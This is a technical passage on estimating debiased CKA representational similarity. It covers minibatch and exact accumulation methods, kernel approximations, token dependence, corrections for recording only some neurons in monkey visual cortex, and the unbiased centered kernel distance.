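An estimator that is right on average can still give a high score by chance. In the four-example case, one random reordering in three gets a perfect debiased score. The shuffling test gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the pairing of examples were random. To calculate it, Gröger and colleagues add 1 to the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, then divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. They recommend at least 200 shuffles, which allow a p-value as low as 0.005 and take about 20 milliseconds for a pair of layers, because each shuffle only rearranges an existing Gram matrix. The test is easy to pass, since all 204 pairs of language and vision models in their study did so. But their null calibration, the threshold correction that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also applies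 to all its measures, can still change a conclusion after debiasing. The correlation between debiased CKA and language ability was 0.65 before calibration and −0.01 after it. Subtracting the same threshold from every score would have left the correlation unchanged, so the thresholds must have varied between models by amounts comparable to the differences in their scores.

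## Estimating from minibatches when the model is large

Debiased CKA compares every example with every other, so the obvious way to compute it is to keep all the activations in memory. A convolutional layer with 1,024 channels at 14 × 14 positions has 200,704 neurons. At four bytes per number, its activations for 10,000 images take up 8 GB, and those of 32 such layers take up 257 GB. A heatmap of those layers needs 496 comparisons between different layers and 32 self-terms. Language models have the same problem if every token counts as an example. For 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, the activations of a single layer of 4,096 neurons take up 82 GB.

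### Averaging first and dividing last

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of wide and deep networks by working on one small batch of examples at a time. Let n be the number of examples in the dataset and m the number in a batch. Their algorithm for minibatch CKA has five steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset and split it into batches of m examples.
2. Run one batch through the network and compute an m-by-m Gram matrix for each layer.
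3. Compute HSIC1 for every pair of layers and for every layer with itself, and add each value to its own running total.
4. Discard the activations and take the next batch. After the last batch, reshuffle and start another pass.
5. At the very end, turn the totals into averages and divide once:

CKA = mean HSIC1(K, L) / √(mean HSIC1(K, K) · mean HSIC1(L, L)).

Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and made ten passes over the test set. For the 32 convolutional layers, the activations for one batch take 6.6 GB instead of 257 GB, and the running totals add 528 numbers. Researchers still use the method for large models. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), for example, uses it to compare versions of a medical-imaging transformer whose activations would be impractical to store.

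### Why the average converges

HSIC1 on the full dataset averages the function h over all groups of four distinct examples, and HSIC1 on a batch averages it over the groups inside the batch. Random shuffling treats all examples alike, so every group of four has the same probability of landing in a given batch:

m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)).

Every group is equally likely to appear in a batch, so the expected HSIC1 of a batch equals HSIC1 on the full dataset. By the law of large numbers, the average over many passes approaches that value. The self-terms converge too, so minibatch CKA converges to the debiased CKA of the full dataset, provided that neither self-term is zero on the full dataset. Any batch size m of at least 4 works, and the choice affects the speed of convergence but not the limit.

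Extra passes remove the error from splitting the dataset into minibatches, but the limit is still an estimate from n examples, so it has sampling error.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that statisticians already had an equivalent estimator of HSIC. In *Post Selection Inference with Kernels*, Yamada, Umezu and colleagues (2018) wanted to select the features that depend most on a target and then test whether the dependence was significant. Their test required a statistic with a normal distribution, which HSIC1 on a full sample doesn't have when the variables are independent. So they divided the sample into separate blocks of five or ten examples and averaged HSIC1 over the blocks. Because the blocks are independent, the central limit theorem makes this average approximately normal when there are many blocks. Repeating this with new random blocks gives Nguyen and colleagues' estimator.

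### How much the estimate scatters

Smaller batches lose information because they never compare examples in different batches. With 10,000 examples and batches of 256, one pass compares only 2.6% of all pairs. The cost is easiest to calculate for unrelated layers. On a single batch, the chance scores of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of √(2/(m(m − 3))). One pass averages n/m batches, which reduces it to about √(2/(n(m − 3))) if the self-terms are similar across batches. For 10,000 examples this gives:

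| Estimator | Standard deviation of the chance score |
|---|---|
| Batches of 8, one pass | 0.0063 |
| Batches of 32, one pass | 0.0026 |
| Batches of 256, one pass | 0.0009 |
| Batches of 256, ten passes | 0.0003 |
| Full dataset | 0.00014 |

All of these are too small to see on a heatmap. When the layers are related, batching increases the error by an even smaller proportion, because most of the error then depends on which examples are in the dataset, and one pass uses every example once regardless of batch size.

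*Objectives Matter* (2023), a comparison of vision transformers, used 1,024 examples in batches of 32. It reports no noticeable difference when the batch size varies from 32 to 1,024 or the total varies from a thousand to a million examples. *RegMean++* (2025) used batches as small as 8 for its largest vision transformer. This is reasonable because the method averages HSIC1 before dividing.

Dominant examples are the exception. Suppose ten of 10,000 images have huge activations in the same direction and supply most of a layer's self-term. Their contribution to HSIC1 comes from the 45 pairs they form with one another, and a pass with batches of 256 puts only about 1.1 of these pairs in the same batch on average. Roughly one pass in three includes none of them. Over ten passes the expected number is 11.5, which still leaves a relative error of about 30% in the self-term. The errors partly cancel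 in the ratio if both layers have the same dominant images, but not if the layers come from two networks with different ones. Nguyen and colleagues also made ten passes in their study of dominant images, so that the estimator would converge. In such cases it is worth checking that the score has stopped changing.

A single pass also provides an error bar at no extra cost. Let aᵢ be HSIC1 between the two layers on batch i, let bᵢ and cᵢ be the self-terms, and let A, B and C be their averages. For each batch, compute

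dᵢ = aᵢ/A − bᵢ/(2B) − cᵢ/(2C).

The standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by the square root of the number of batches approximates the relative standard error of CKA. This works when there are many batches, the examples are independent and the score is not close to zero. The batches have to come from one pass, because later passes reuse the same examples.

A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the old one with replacement and recomputes the score on each. Xiong and colleagues recommend it for estimating the variance of a distance built from HSIC, but warn that it is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. For debiased CKA, the spread of the bootstrap scores is still useful, but their average is too high. A bootstrap sample of n examples contains about n pairs of duplicates, which HSIC1 treats as different examples, so almost all the bias it was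 designed to remove returns. Resampling whole batches from one pass reduces this bias, because no batch then contains an example twice.

### Two shortcuts that fail

If the standard estimator HSIC0 is used on each batch, its bias depends on the batch size m instead of the full sample size n. Chun and colleagues derived the expected score when biased HSIC values are averaged over many trials before the division, and the bias remains. Averaging over more batches therefore reduces the score's variance but not its bias. The table applies the formulas from the section on bias to two cases. In the first, the layers are unrelated and each has 4,096 independent neurons. In the second, the population CKA is 0.20 and both layers have an effective dimensionality of 50.

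| Batch size | Unrelated layers, width 4,096 | Population CKA of 0.20, dimensionality 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 (no batching) | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Two studies that used this shortcut with different batch sizes could therefore report very different scores for the same pair of layers. A researcher who reduced the batch size to fit a larger model into memory could conclude that larger models have more similar layers.

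The other shortcut is to compute a debiased CKA score for every batch and average the scores. Each score is a ratio with its own bias, which averaging doesn't remove. The bias can be large. For example, let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let y equal x three times out of four and −x otherwise. The correlation is 0.5, so the population CKA is 0.25. If three or four examples in a batch of four have the same value of x, the U-centered Gram matrix is zero and the batch has no score. The same applies to y, and only 17% of batches have a score. In about 69% of those, x and y divide the examples into the same two pairs, which gives a score of 1. In the rest they divide them differently, which gives −0.5. The average is 0.54, more than twice the correct value, and using more batches doesn't reduce it. Averaging the cross-terms and self-terms separately before dividing gives the correct value.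 The mean cross-term is 0.25 and both mean self-terms are 1, because the averages now include the zero terms from batches without a score.

With batches of 256, this bias is usually small, but it can be large when a few examples dominate. In the earlier case of ten dominant images among 10,000, about 77% of batches contain none of them. The average of the batch scores would therefore mostly reflect the ordinary images, whereas the score for the full dataset would mostly reflect the ten. Someone who wants a score for the ordinary images would do better to remove the dominant ones openly, because the batch average changes with the batch size.

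Soares and colleagues criticise batched approximations of similarity measures in general because they have no error bounds and can give inconsistent results. The criticism is fair for both shortcuts but applies less to the method of Nguyen and colleagues. That method has a proof of convergence, although the proof doesn't show how large the error is after ten passes.

### Exact accumulation for linear kernels

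With a linear kernel we can often avoid the approximation. Linear CKA depends on the examples only through YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, and each of these is a sum with one term per example. We can therefore add up the contributions of each batch in one pass and get the same result as loading the whole dataset at once.

Centering requires the mean activations x̄ and ȳ, which we don't know until the pass over the data is finished. We can accumulate the sums of the raw activations and of their products, then compute the centered version of YᵀX at the end as YᵀX − nȳx̄ᵀ. If the means are large compared with the fluctuations, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers and magnifies rounding errors. Accumulating in 64-bit arithmetic helps, as does first subtracting a rough mean, such as that of the first batch, from all the activations, which doesn't affect the result.

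The debiased version also needs the squared length of every centered activation vector. Their sum over the examples comes from the diagonal of XᵀX. The remaining term is the sum of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²‖yᵢ − ȳ‖², which seems to require a second pass. But if uᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖² and vᵢ = ‖yᵢ‖² are the squared lengths of the raw activations, it equals

Σuᵢvᵢ − 2x̄·Σvᵢxᵢ − 2ȳ·Σuᵢyᵢ + ‖ȳ‖²Σuᵢ + ‖x̄‖²Σvᵢ + 4x̄ᵀXᵀYȳ − 3n‖x̄‖²‖ȳ‖²,

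and we can accumulate every sum in this formula during the same pass.

Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) implements the debiased formula for activations that fit in memory. It generates 100 examples of ten random features as the first layer, then adds independent noise of the same variance to make the second. The population CKA is exactly 0.5, while the standard estimate is 0.558 and the debiased estimate is 0.513. The code gets the same two estimates from the feature form and from the Gram matrices.

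The drawback of exact accumulation is that it needs a separate matrix for every pair of layers. Gram matrices need only one per layer, because we can compare them afterwards. For 32 layers, 10,000 examples and 32-bit numbers, the memory requirements are:

| What we keep in memory | Layers of 4,096 neurons | Layers of 200,704 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 5.2 GB | 257 GB |
| A Gram matrix per layer | 12.8 GB | 12.8 GB |
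| Feature products for every pair | 35 GB | 85,000 GB |
| Activations for a batch of 256 | 0.13 GB | 6.6 GB |

Exact accumulation is therefore best for comparing a few pairs of moderately wide layers on very many examples. With a million examples, the feature products stay the same size, while each Gram matrix grows to 4,000 GB. For convolutional layers and a dataset of ordinary size, full Gram matrices are better. We can build them in pieces by computing the dot products between two blocks of examples at a time. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* assembled its Gram matrices from blocks of rows and applied HSIC1 once to the complete matrices, so its scores contain no error from batching.

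Reducing the number of features in each layer also saves memory. *RADIO1D* (2026), which compares token positions in a vision model, samples the examples and tokens at random and multiplies the activations by a random matrix that reduces them to d features. The dot products between examples stay correct on average, but their random errors inflate the self-terms by a factor of about 1 + (D + 1)/d, where D is the effective dimensionality. With D = 50 and d = 512, the factor is 1.10. If each layer has its own random matrix, the cross-term is not inflated, so the score in this example is about 9% too low.

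### Low-rank approximations for RBF kernels

With an RBF kernel there are no feature products to accumulate, but minibatch CKA works unchanged as long as the bandwidth stays fixed. Resetting the bandwidth to each batch's median distance would change the kernel between batches, and the convergence proof would no longer apply. It is better to estimate the median once from a few thousand examples.

The alternative is to find r features per example whose dot products approximate the kernel. If Φ is the n-by-r matrix of these features, then K ≈ ΦΦᵀ, and we can treat Φ as the activation matrix of a layer with r neurons and accumulate exactly over minibatches. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues adapted two such approximations to HSIC in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*.

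The Nyström method picks r examples as reference points. Let G be the n-by-r matrix of kernel values between all the examples and the reference points, and W the r-by-r matrix of kernel values among the reference points. The approximation is

K ≈ GW⁻¹Gᵀ, with Φ = GW^(−1/2).

Only the activations of the reference points have to stay in memory. For 1,000 images and the 200,704-neuron layer, they take up 0.8 GB.

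Random Fourier features use random waves instead of reference points. We draw vectors ω₁, …, ω_s whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ, and give each example x the 2s features cos(ωⱼ·x)/√s and sin(ωⱼ·x)/√s. The dot product of the feature vectors for x and x′ is the average of cos(ωⱼ·(x − x′)) over the s draws, and its expected value equals the RBF kernel with bandwidth σ.

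Both methods are less accurate at narrow bandwidths. The Gram matrix is then close to the identity, which no matrix of rank r can approximate well if r is much smaller than n. With 1,000 random Fourier features, the error in the similarity of two distant examples is about 0.03, almost as large as the typical similarity of 0.04 at a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance. The errors also inflate the self-terms, just as a random projection does. These errors matter much less at bandwidths of 0.8 times the median distance or more.

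Zhang and colleagues compared the two approximations with block HSIC on artificial data with weak, nonlinear dependence. They used 200 random features, 200 reference points or blocks of 200, so that the methods needed similar amounts of computation. Random Fourier features detected the dependence most often for a given number of examples, followed by the Nyström method and then the blocks. The blocks' poor result is consistent with the table of standard deviations, since batching hurts most when the variables are nearly independent. Two layers of trained networks are usually far from independent, so this ranking is weak evidence against minibatch CKA. For RBF kernels, minibatch CKA has the advantage of no approximation error to check, only random error that more passes will reduce.

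### Tokens from the same text

All the results so far assume that the examples are drawn independently. Tokens from the same text are not independent, and HSIC1 includes comparisons between them, so unrelated layers can score above 0.

Batching can make this much worse. A language model processes whole texts, so the most convenient batch consists of all the tokens in a few of them. With eight texts of 512 tokens, one comparison in eight is between tokens of the same text. With 10,000 texts in a single batch, it is one in 10,000. Suppose that each of two unrelated layers has 50 independent features of equal variance, and that the tokens of a text share half of this variance. If every batch contains N complete texts, minibatch CKA converges to about 50/(50 + 4N) instead of 0:

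| Tokens in each batch | Score of two unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| All 512 tokens of 8 texts | 0.6 |
| All 512 tokens of 256 texts | 0.05 |
| One token from each of 256 texts | 0 |

The number of texts matters far more here than the number of tokens. A batch of 4,096 tokens from eight texts may behave like a batch of eight. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compares models trained from different random starts, combines the token positions of all its evaluation sequences into one matrix before computing linear CKA. This is much safer than computing HSIC1 separately on small groups of complete sequences.

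The method in the last row of the table draws every token in a batch from a different text, so the examples are independent and HSIC1 is unbiased again. We can save ten random tokens from each text, which takes 1.6 GB for 10,000 texts and 4,096 neurons, and never put two tokens from the same text in one batch. Later passes can group the tokens differently. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) covers a similar case, where each batch contains several altered copies of the same image. It shows that the estimator for independent examples has a large bias with two copies per image, and derives a correction that counts pairs from the same image separately.

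Many studies avoid the issue by reducing each text to one vector. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the activations at the last position of each prompt. Others average over all positions (mean pooling). Either choice shrinks the data so much that minibatches are often unnecessary. But pooling changes the quantity we are estimating, because a score for pooled vectors doesn't measure how a layer arranges the tokens within a text.

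The choice of tokens can affect the score far more than the choice of estimator. When Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with a vision model, debiased CKA was 0.410 for activations averaged over the generated tokens and 0.184 for activations averaged over the prompt tokens. Repeating the generation with five random seeds changed the scores little, with an average standard deviation of 0.005.

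Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the layers within each of 16 language models, using mean-pooled activations for 10,000 passages per model. With so many passages, the standard and debiased scores were nearly identical. Their measure, effective depth, is 1 divided by the average entry in a model's CKA heatmap, so we can convert their results back into CKA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the marker that opens each text are up to 310 times the usual size, and excluding that marker raised the average CKA between layers from about 0.68 to 0.87. In Gemma-3-12b, the average rose from about 0.43 to between 0.70 and 0.88 when they excluded the first token, scaled every token's activation vector to the same length before averaging, or removed the largest principal components.

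## When only some of the neurons are recorded

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few examples but not for having too few neurons, which is the usual situation in neuroscience. An electrode array records from a few hundred sites in a brain region that contains far more neurons, and researchers want to compare whole regions. For such comparisons, the population value is the score we would get from unlimited examples and unlimited neurons.

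### Each neuron paired with itself

Imagine a brain region in which every neuron follows one of 100 independent patterns across the images. The patterns are equally common and all have variance 1, so the region's effective dimensionality is 100. Two neurons have a covariance of 1 if they follow the same pattern and 0 otherwise. We record 100 randomly chosen neurons in one animal and 100 in another animal whose region has the same organisation. We show both animals unlimited images, so the choice of images adds no error. The population CKA, computed from every neuron in both regions, is 1.

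Linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of neurons. There are 10,000 pairs between the two recordings, and about one in 100 shares a pattern, so their HSIC is about 100. There are also 10,000 pairs within each recording, but 100 of them pair a neuron with itself and so always share a pattern. The other 9,900 pairs add about 99, so the HSIC of a recording with itself is about 199. CKA is therefore about 100/199, or 0.50.

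Chun and colleagues derive the general result. If all neurons have the same variance,

expected debiased CKA ≈ CKA / √((1 + (D_X − 1)/p)(1 + (D_Y − 1)/q)),

where p and q are the numbers of neurons we recorded and D_X and D_Y are the population dimensionalities. For two identical representations, whose correct score is 1, the formula gives:

| Neurons recorded on each side | D = 20 | D = 100 | D = 500 |
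|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so showing more images doesn't reduce the bias. Unequal variances make the bias worse. For example, if half of the neurons never respond, recording 100 neurons gives about as much bias as recording 50 responsive ones.

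Standard CKA has both errors, and they act in opposite directions. Suppose we have 100 examples and 100 neurons per side, and the dimensionality is 100. The formulas of Chun and colleagues then give approximately:

| | Population CKA | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical representations | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated representations | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Debiasing moves the score for identical representations further from the correct value. It is still worth doing, because a score of 0.33 without debiasing could come from two unrelated regions.

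*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains the same loss through principal components. With few neurons, the sample's components are mixtures of the population's components. The population's largest components are almost unchanged in the sample, but those below a certain size are spread over many sample components, and their overlap with the other representation is lost.

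### When a layer counts as a sample

None of this applies when we record a whole layer and want to know about that layer, because each neuron's covariance with itself is then part of the layer's geometry. In a layer of ten uncorrelated neurons, the self-term consists only of these covariances, and CKA would be undefined without them.

The bias returns if we keep only some of the units, for example to save memory. If we keep 500 random units from each of two layers of 4,096, and both layers have an effective dimensionality of 50, the score is about 8% too low. Leaving out the self-pairs would make it about 1% too high, because the score for the full layers also includes self-pairs.

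The size of the reduction doesn't depend on how well the representations match. If we compare several fully observed models with the same brain recording, the recording's self-term is the same for each, so the models' ranking is preserved on average. Comparisons between brain regions are less reliable, because regions differ in dimensionality and in the number of recorded neurons.

Other similarity measures can also reverse the order of the models when only some of the neurons are recorded. Kang and colleagues built an artificial brain and two models. The first model shared the brain's three largest components, and the second shared the next three, but more strongly. They scored both with a version of SVCCA that gives the top ten components equal weight. The second model scored higher with all the neurons, but the first scored higher with 30 neurons and 200 examples, because sampling had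 distorted the smaller components more.

### Correcting the self-terms

The remedy of Chun and colleagues is to leave out the pairs in which a neuron meets itself, just as HSIC1 leaves out the pairs in which an example does. Let K_α be the Gram matrix of neuron α alone. HSIC1(K, K) is the sum of HSIC1(K_α, K_β) over all pairs of neurons, so the corrected self-term is

[HSIC1(K, K) − Σ_α HSIC1(K_α, K_α)] / (p(p − 1)).

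The cross-term compares neurons from two different recordings, so it contains no self-pairs and we only have to divide it by pq. In the example with 100 patterns, the self-term becomes (199 − 100)/9,900 = 0.01 and the cross-term is 100/10,000 = 0.01, which gives the correct score of 1. Xiong and colleagues show how to compute each single-neuron term from four sums of powers of that neuron's responses, so the correction takes little extra time.

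If both sides contain the same neurons, as when we compare two presentations of the same images, the cross-term has self-pairs too. The estimator of Chun and colleagues removes those as well.

They tested it on artificial data with a population CKA of 1. The inputs had 300 independent dimensions, and each neuron computed a random weighted sum of them. With 200 neurons per side, the formula predicts a debiased score of 0.40, and the simulations agreed with its predictions. The corrected estimator stayed close to 1 as they varied the number of examples, the number of neurons and the dimensionality.

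The correction increases variance. If we record only ten neurons in the example with 100 patterns, there is a 63% chance that no two of them share a pattern. The corrected self-term is then zero and the score is undefined. With more neurons the score is defined but can exceed 1, because the corrected self-terms no longer guarantee an upper limit.

It is tempting to keep the debiased score and divide it by the factor in the formula. That requires the population dimensionality, and the usual estimate of it has the same problem. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, find that

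1/(estimated D) ≈ 1/n + 1/p + 1/D

on average, if all examples and all neurons vary by similar amounts. With 1,000 examples, 100 neurons and a true dimensionality of 100, the estimate is about 48. The factor would then be 0.68 instead of 0.50, and the correction would raise the score only from 0.50 to 0.74. Their own estimator of dimensionality averages over distinct examples and distinct neurons. It also has a version for fully observed layers that corrects only for the examples, which is the one to use for the chance-score formulas when they call for a population value.

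Kang and colleagues correct the components instead. They assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, fit its exponent to the recording, calculate how much each component should have spread, and search for the overlaps that best explain the observed ones. On artificial data with a correct score of 1, the corrected score was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. They also compared various models with 20 of 103 neurons recorded in the visual area V2, and the correction raised the scores. The scores for the full V2 population are unknown, so we can't tell whether the higher scores are right. Chun and colleagues' estimator is the safer choice for a single score because it requires no assumptions about the eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues' method is useful for finding which components match.

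### Monkey visual cortex

Chun and colleagues applied their estimator to recordings from two monkeys that viewed about 20,000 photographs of objects. The arrays had 1,046 electrodes in one monkey and 960 in the other, and each electrode counts as one neuron. The arrays covered V1, where neurons act as simple filters, and two later areas that are sensitive to meaning, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

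The first test compared two random, non-overlapping sets of electrodes from the same region of the same animal, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. Standard and debiased CKA were well below 1 and rose with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

Between the two animals, the corrected scores were about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. They barely changed with the number of electrodes, so undersampling doesn't explain the decline, though noise might explain part of it. Xiong and colleagues show that noise that is independent across neurons leaves the corrected HSIC terms unbiased, even with one presentation per image. But neurons in one animal also fluctuate together, for instance when the animal is more or less alert. This shared noise usually inflates each animal's self-term and adds nothing to the cross-term between animals,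 so it lowers the score. Using more images or electrodes doesn't correct this bias, but two presentations of each image are enough if the estimator always takes the two neurons in a pair from different presentations.

In a separate test with 30 presentations of 100 images, Chun and colleagues found that responses were less consistent across presentations in IT than in V1 and V4. If electrodes share some of that noise, the value of 0.3 understates how similar IT is in the two monkeys.

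The similarity between animals also provides a baseline for judging models. Chun and colleagues compared the recordings with the image classifiers ResNet18 and CORnet-S, using 1,000 images. With every estimator, V1 was most similar to early layers and IT to late ones, and the match with V1 was closer. But the similarity between the two monkeys fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT, so relative to another monkey, the models were about equally close to V1, V4 and IT. Debiased CKA could not have supported this conclusion, because its scores for V4 and IT were still rising when all available electrodes were used.

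The same correction applies when neurons and images swap roles. To see how far a region separates two categories of object, Chun and colleagues compared the responses of the same neurons to each category. A low CKA means that the region represents the categories differently. The corrected CKA was close to 1 for every pair of categories in V1 and generally fell towards IT, faster for natural objects than for artificial ones. Debiased CKA, by contrast, was low for many pairs in V1, which would suggest that V1 already distinguishes kinds of object.

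### What a zero on random matrices shows

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA scores were near zero for their random matrices. They took this as evidence that debiased CKA is insensitive to the ratio of features to examples, and used it to compare brain regions with different numbers of voxels.

Chun and colleagues dispute this reading. Recording too few neurons multiplies the score by a factor below 1, which leaves a score of 0 unchanged, so a test with unrelated matrices can't detect this bias. They add that standard CKA also falls to 0 for such matrices if the number of neurons stays fixed and the number of examples grows, so the zero shows only that the error from sampling examples is gone.

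Chun and colleagues are right about the logic, but most of Murphy and colleagues' findings don't depend on the disputed point. For example, Murphy and colleagues found that early visual regions match lower layers and later regions match upper layers. This finding still holds because it compares the layers of one network with the same voxels, and the factor for the voxels is the same for each layer.

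Differences in score between regions are more doubtful. If V1 (997 voxels on average) and the left fusiform face area (112) both had a dimensionality of 100 and matched a network layer equally well, the face area would still score about 24% lower. This estimate treats voxels as a random sample from a larger population, which is debatable. A region's voxels cover all of it, so a researcher could instead regard them as a complete readout at a coarse scale, in which case no correction would be needed.

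### Why CKA has no unbiased estimator

Even with corrected self-terms, CKA keeps the small bias that comes from the division. Xiong and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula can avoid this. They take two independent patterns of equal variance. Every neuron in the first system follows pattern 1. In the second system, a fraction t of the neurons follow pattern 1 and the rest follow pattern 2. The cross-term is t, and the self-terms are 1 and t² + (1 − t)², so

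CKA = t / √(2t² − 2t + 1).

We record q neurons from the second system and count those that follow pattern 1. Only this count carries information about t. Any estimator assigns a score to each possible count, and its average is the sum of these scores, each weighted by the probability of its count. Each probability is a polynomial in t of degree q, so the average is also a polynomial in t.

But CKA is not a polynomial in t. If it were some polynomial P, then P² × (2t² − 2t + 1) would equal t². Both sides have degree 2 only if P is a constant, and no constant satisfies the equation. An estimator can therefore be right on average at isolated values of t, but not throughout any interval.

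The same argument applies when we observe every neuron and sample only the examples. Suppose that images of three kinds appear with probabilities t, t and 1 − 2t. One layer's only neuron responds with 1 to the first kind and 0 to the others, and another layer's only neuron responds with 1 to the first two kinds and 0 to the third. CKA is then (1 − 2t)/(2 − 2t), which isn't a polynomial in t either, but the expected value of any estimator based on n images is one. Therefore, no correction can make debiased CKA exactly unbiased for complete layers.

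### A distance without the division

If we give up the division, we can have an unbiased estimate. Xiong and colleagues study the centered kernel distance (CKD), whose square is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L),

with each Gram matrix divided by its number of neurons. CKA measures the angle between two centered kernels, and CKD measures the straight-line distance between them. To estimate CKD², they use the corrected self-terms and HSIC1 for the cross-term. Each term is right on average, so their sum is too. With the 100 patterns, the estimate averages 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0, as it should for identical regions. With the self-pairs left in, it would average about 0.02. Single estimates can be negative.

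Xiong and colleagues also prove a limit on the variance. Let ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. Then

variance of the estimate ≤ C × (CKD² × ε + ε²).

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be, not directly on the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Many other estimation problems need exponentially more data as that number grows. When two representations are nearly identical, the first term almost vanishes and the error shrinks faster. The constants in the proof are very large (one is 65,536), so the bound shows how the error shrinks with more data but is too loose to use as an error bar.

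The sum ε is useful for planning an experiment. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons per side, ε is 0.021. Increasing the number of images to 100,000 lowers it by only 5%, while doubling the neurons to 200 per side nearly halves it. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of images and neurons, unless one costs much more to collect than the other.

They checked the predicted pattern in three settings. In random one-layer networks with inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, the variance relative to CKD² did not grow with the dimension. With many images and neurons, it fell as the dimension grew, because the networks became more alike. In convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the variance followed the same pattern for ImageNet photographs as for pictures of objects on white backgrounds. It also followed this pattern in V1, V4 and IT of the two monkeys that Chun and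 colleagues had studied. The variance of CKA followed no such regular pattern and differed greatly between settings.

In a last experiment, Xiong and colleagues compared four networks and six monkey recordings with one another and checked how well small samples reproduced the true order of the distances. Samples that balanced the number of images and neurons did about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many of one but fewer of the other. CKD recovered its true order more accurately than CKA recovered its own, especially from small samples. The researchers attribute this to the extra quantities that have to be estimated for CKA's denominator. But large differences in response strength are easy to detect, and CKD's order partly reflects them, so its more reliable ranking may not be the one a researcher wants.

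CKD is also convenient for comparing many systems at once. We can put the estimated HSIC values for all pairs in a matrix, set any negative eigenvalues to zero, and use the result to compute coordinates for each system. The distances between these coordinates exactly equal the CKD values from the corrected matrix. The correction never moves the matrix further from the true one, though it adds a little bias. With the arccosine of CKA, coordinates can generally match the distances only approximately.

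CKD loses the invariance to scale that was one reason for using CKA. If we double all the activations of a layer whose HSIC with itself is h, its CKA with the original is still 1, but CKD² is (4 − 1)²h = 9h. If two unrelated layers each have an HSIC of h with themselves and we halve the activations of both, their CKA is 0, but CKD² is only 2h/16 = 0.125h. CKD therefore puts the two unrelated layers much closer together than the layer and its doubled copy.

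A difference in response strength may be meaningful within one kind of recording, but it usually isn't between a brain and a model, because voltages and activations have no common unit and the distance then depends on the units we choose. CKD also has no fixed upper limit against which to judge whether a value is large. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and don't claim that CKD is better than other measures. Dividing each centered kernel by its norm before taking the distance would remove the dependence on scale, but the squared distance would then be 2 − 2 CKA, which has no unbiased estimator either.
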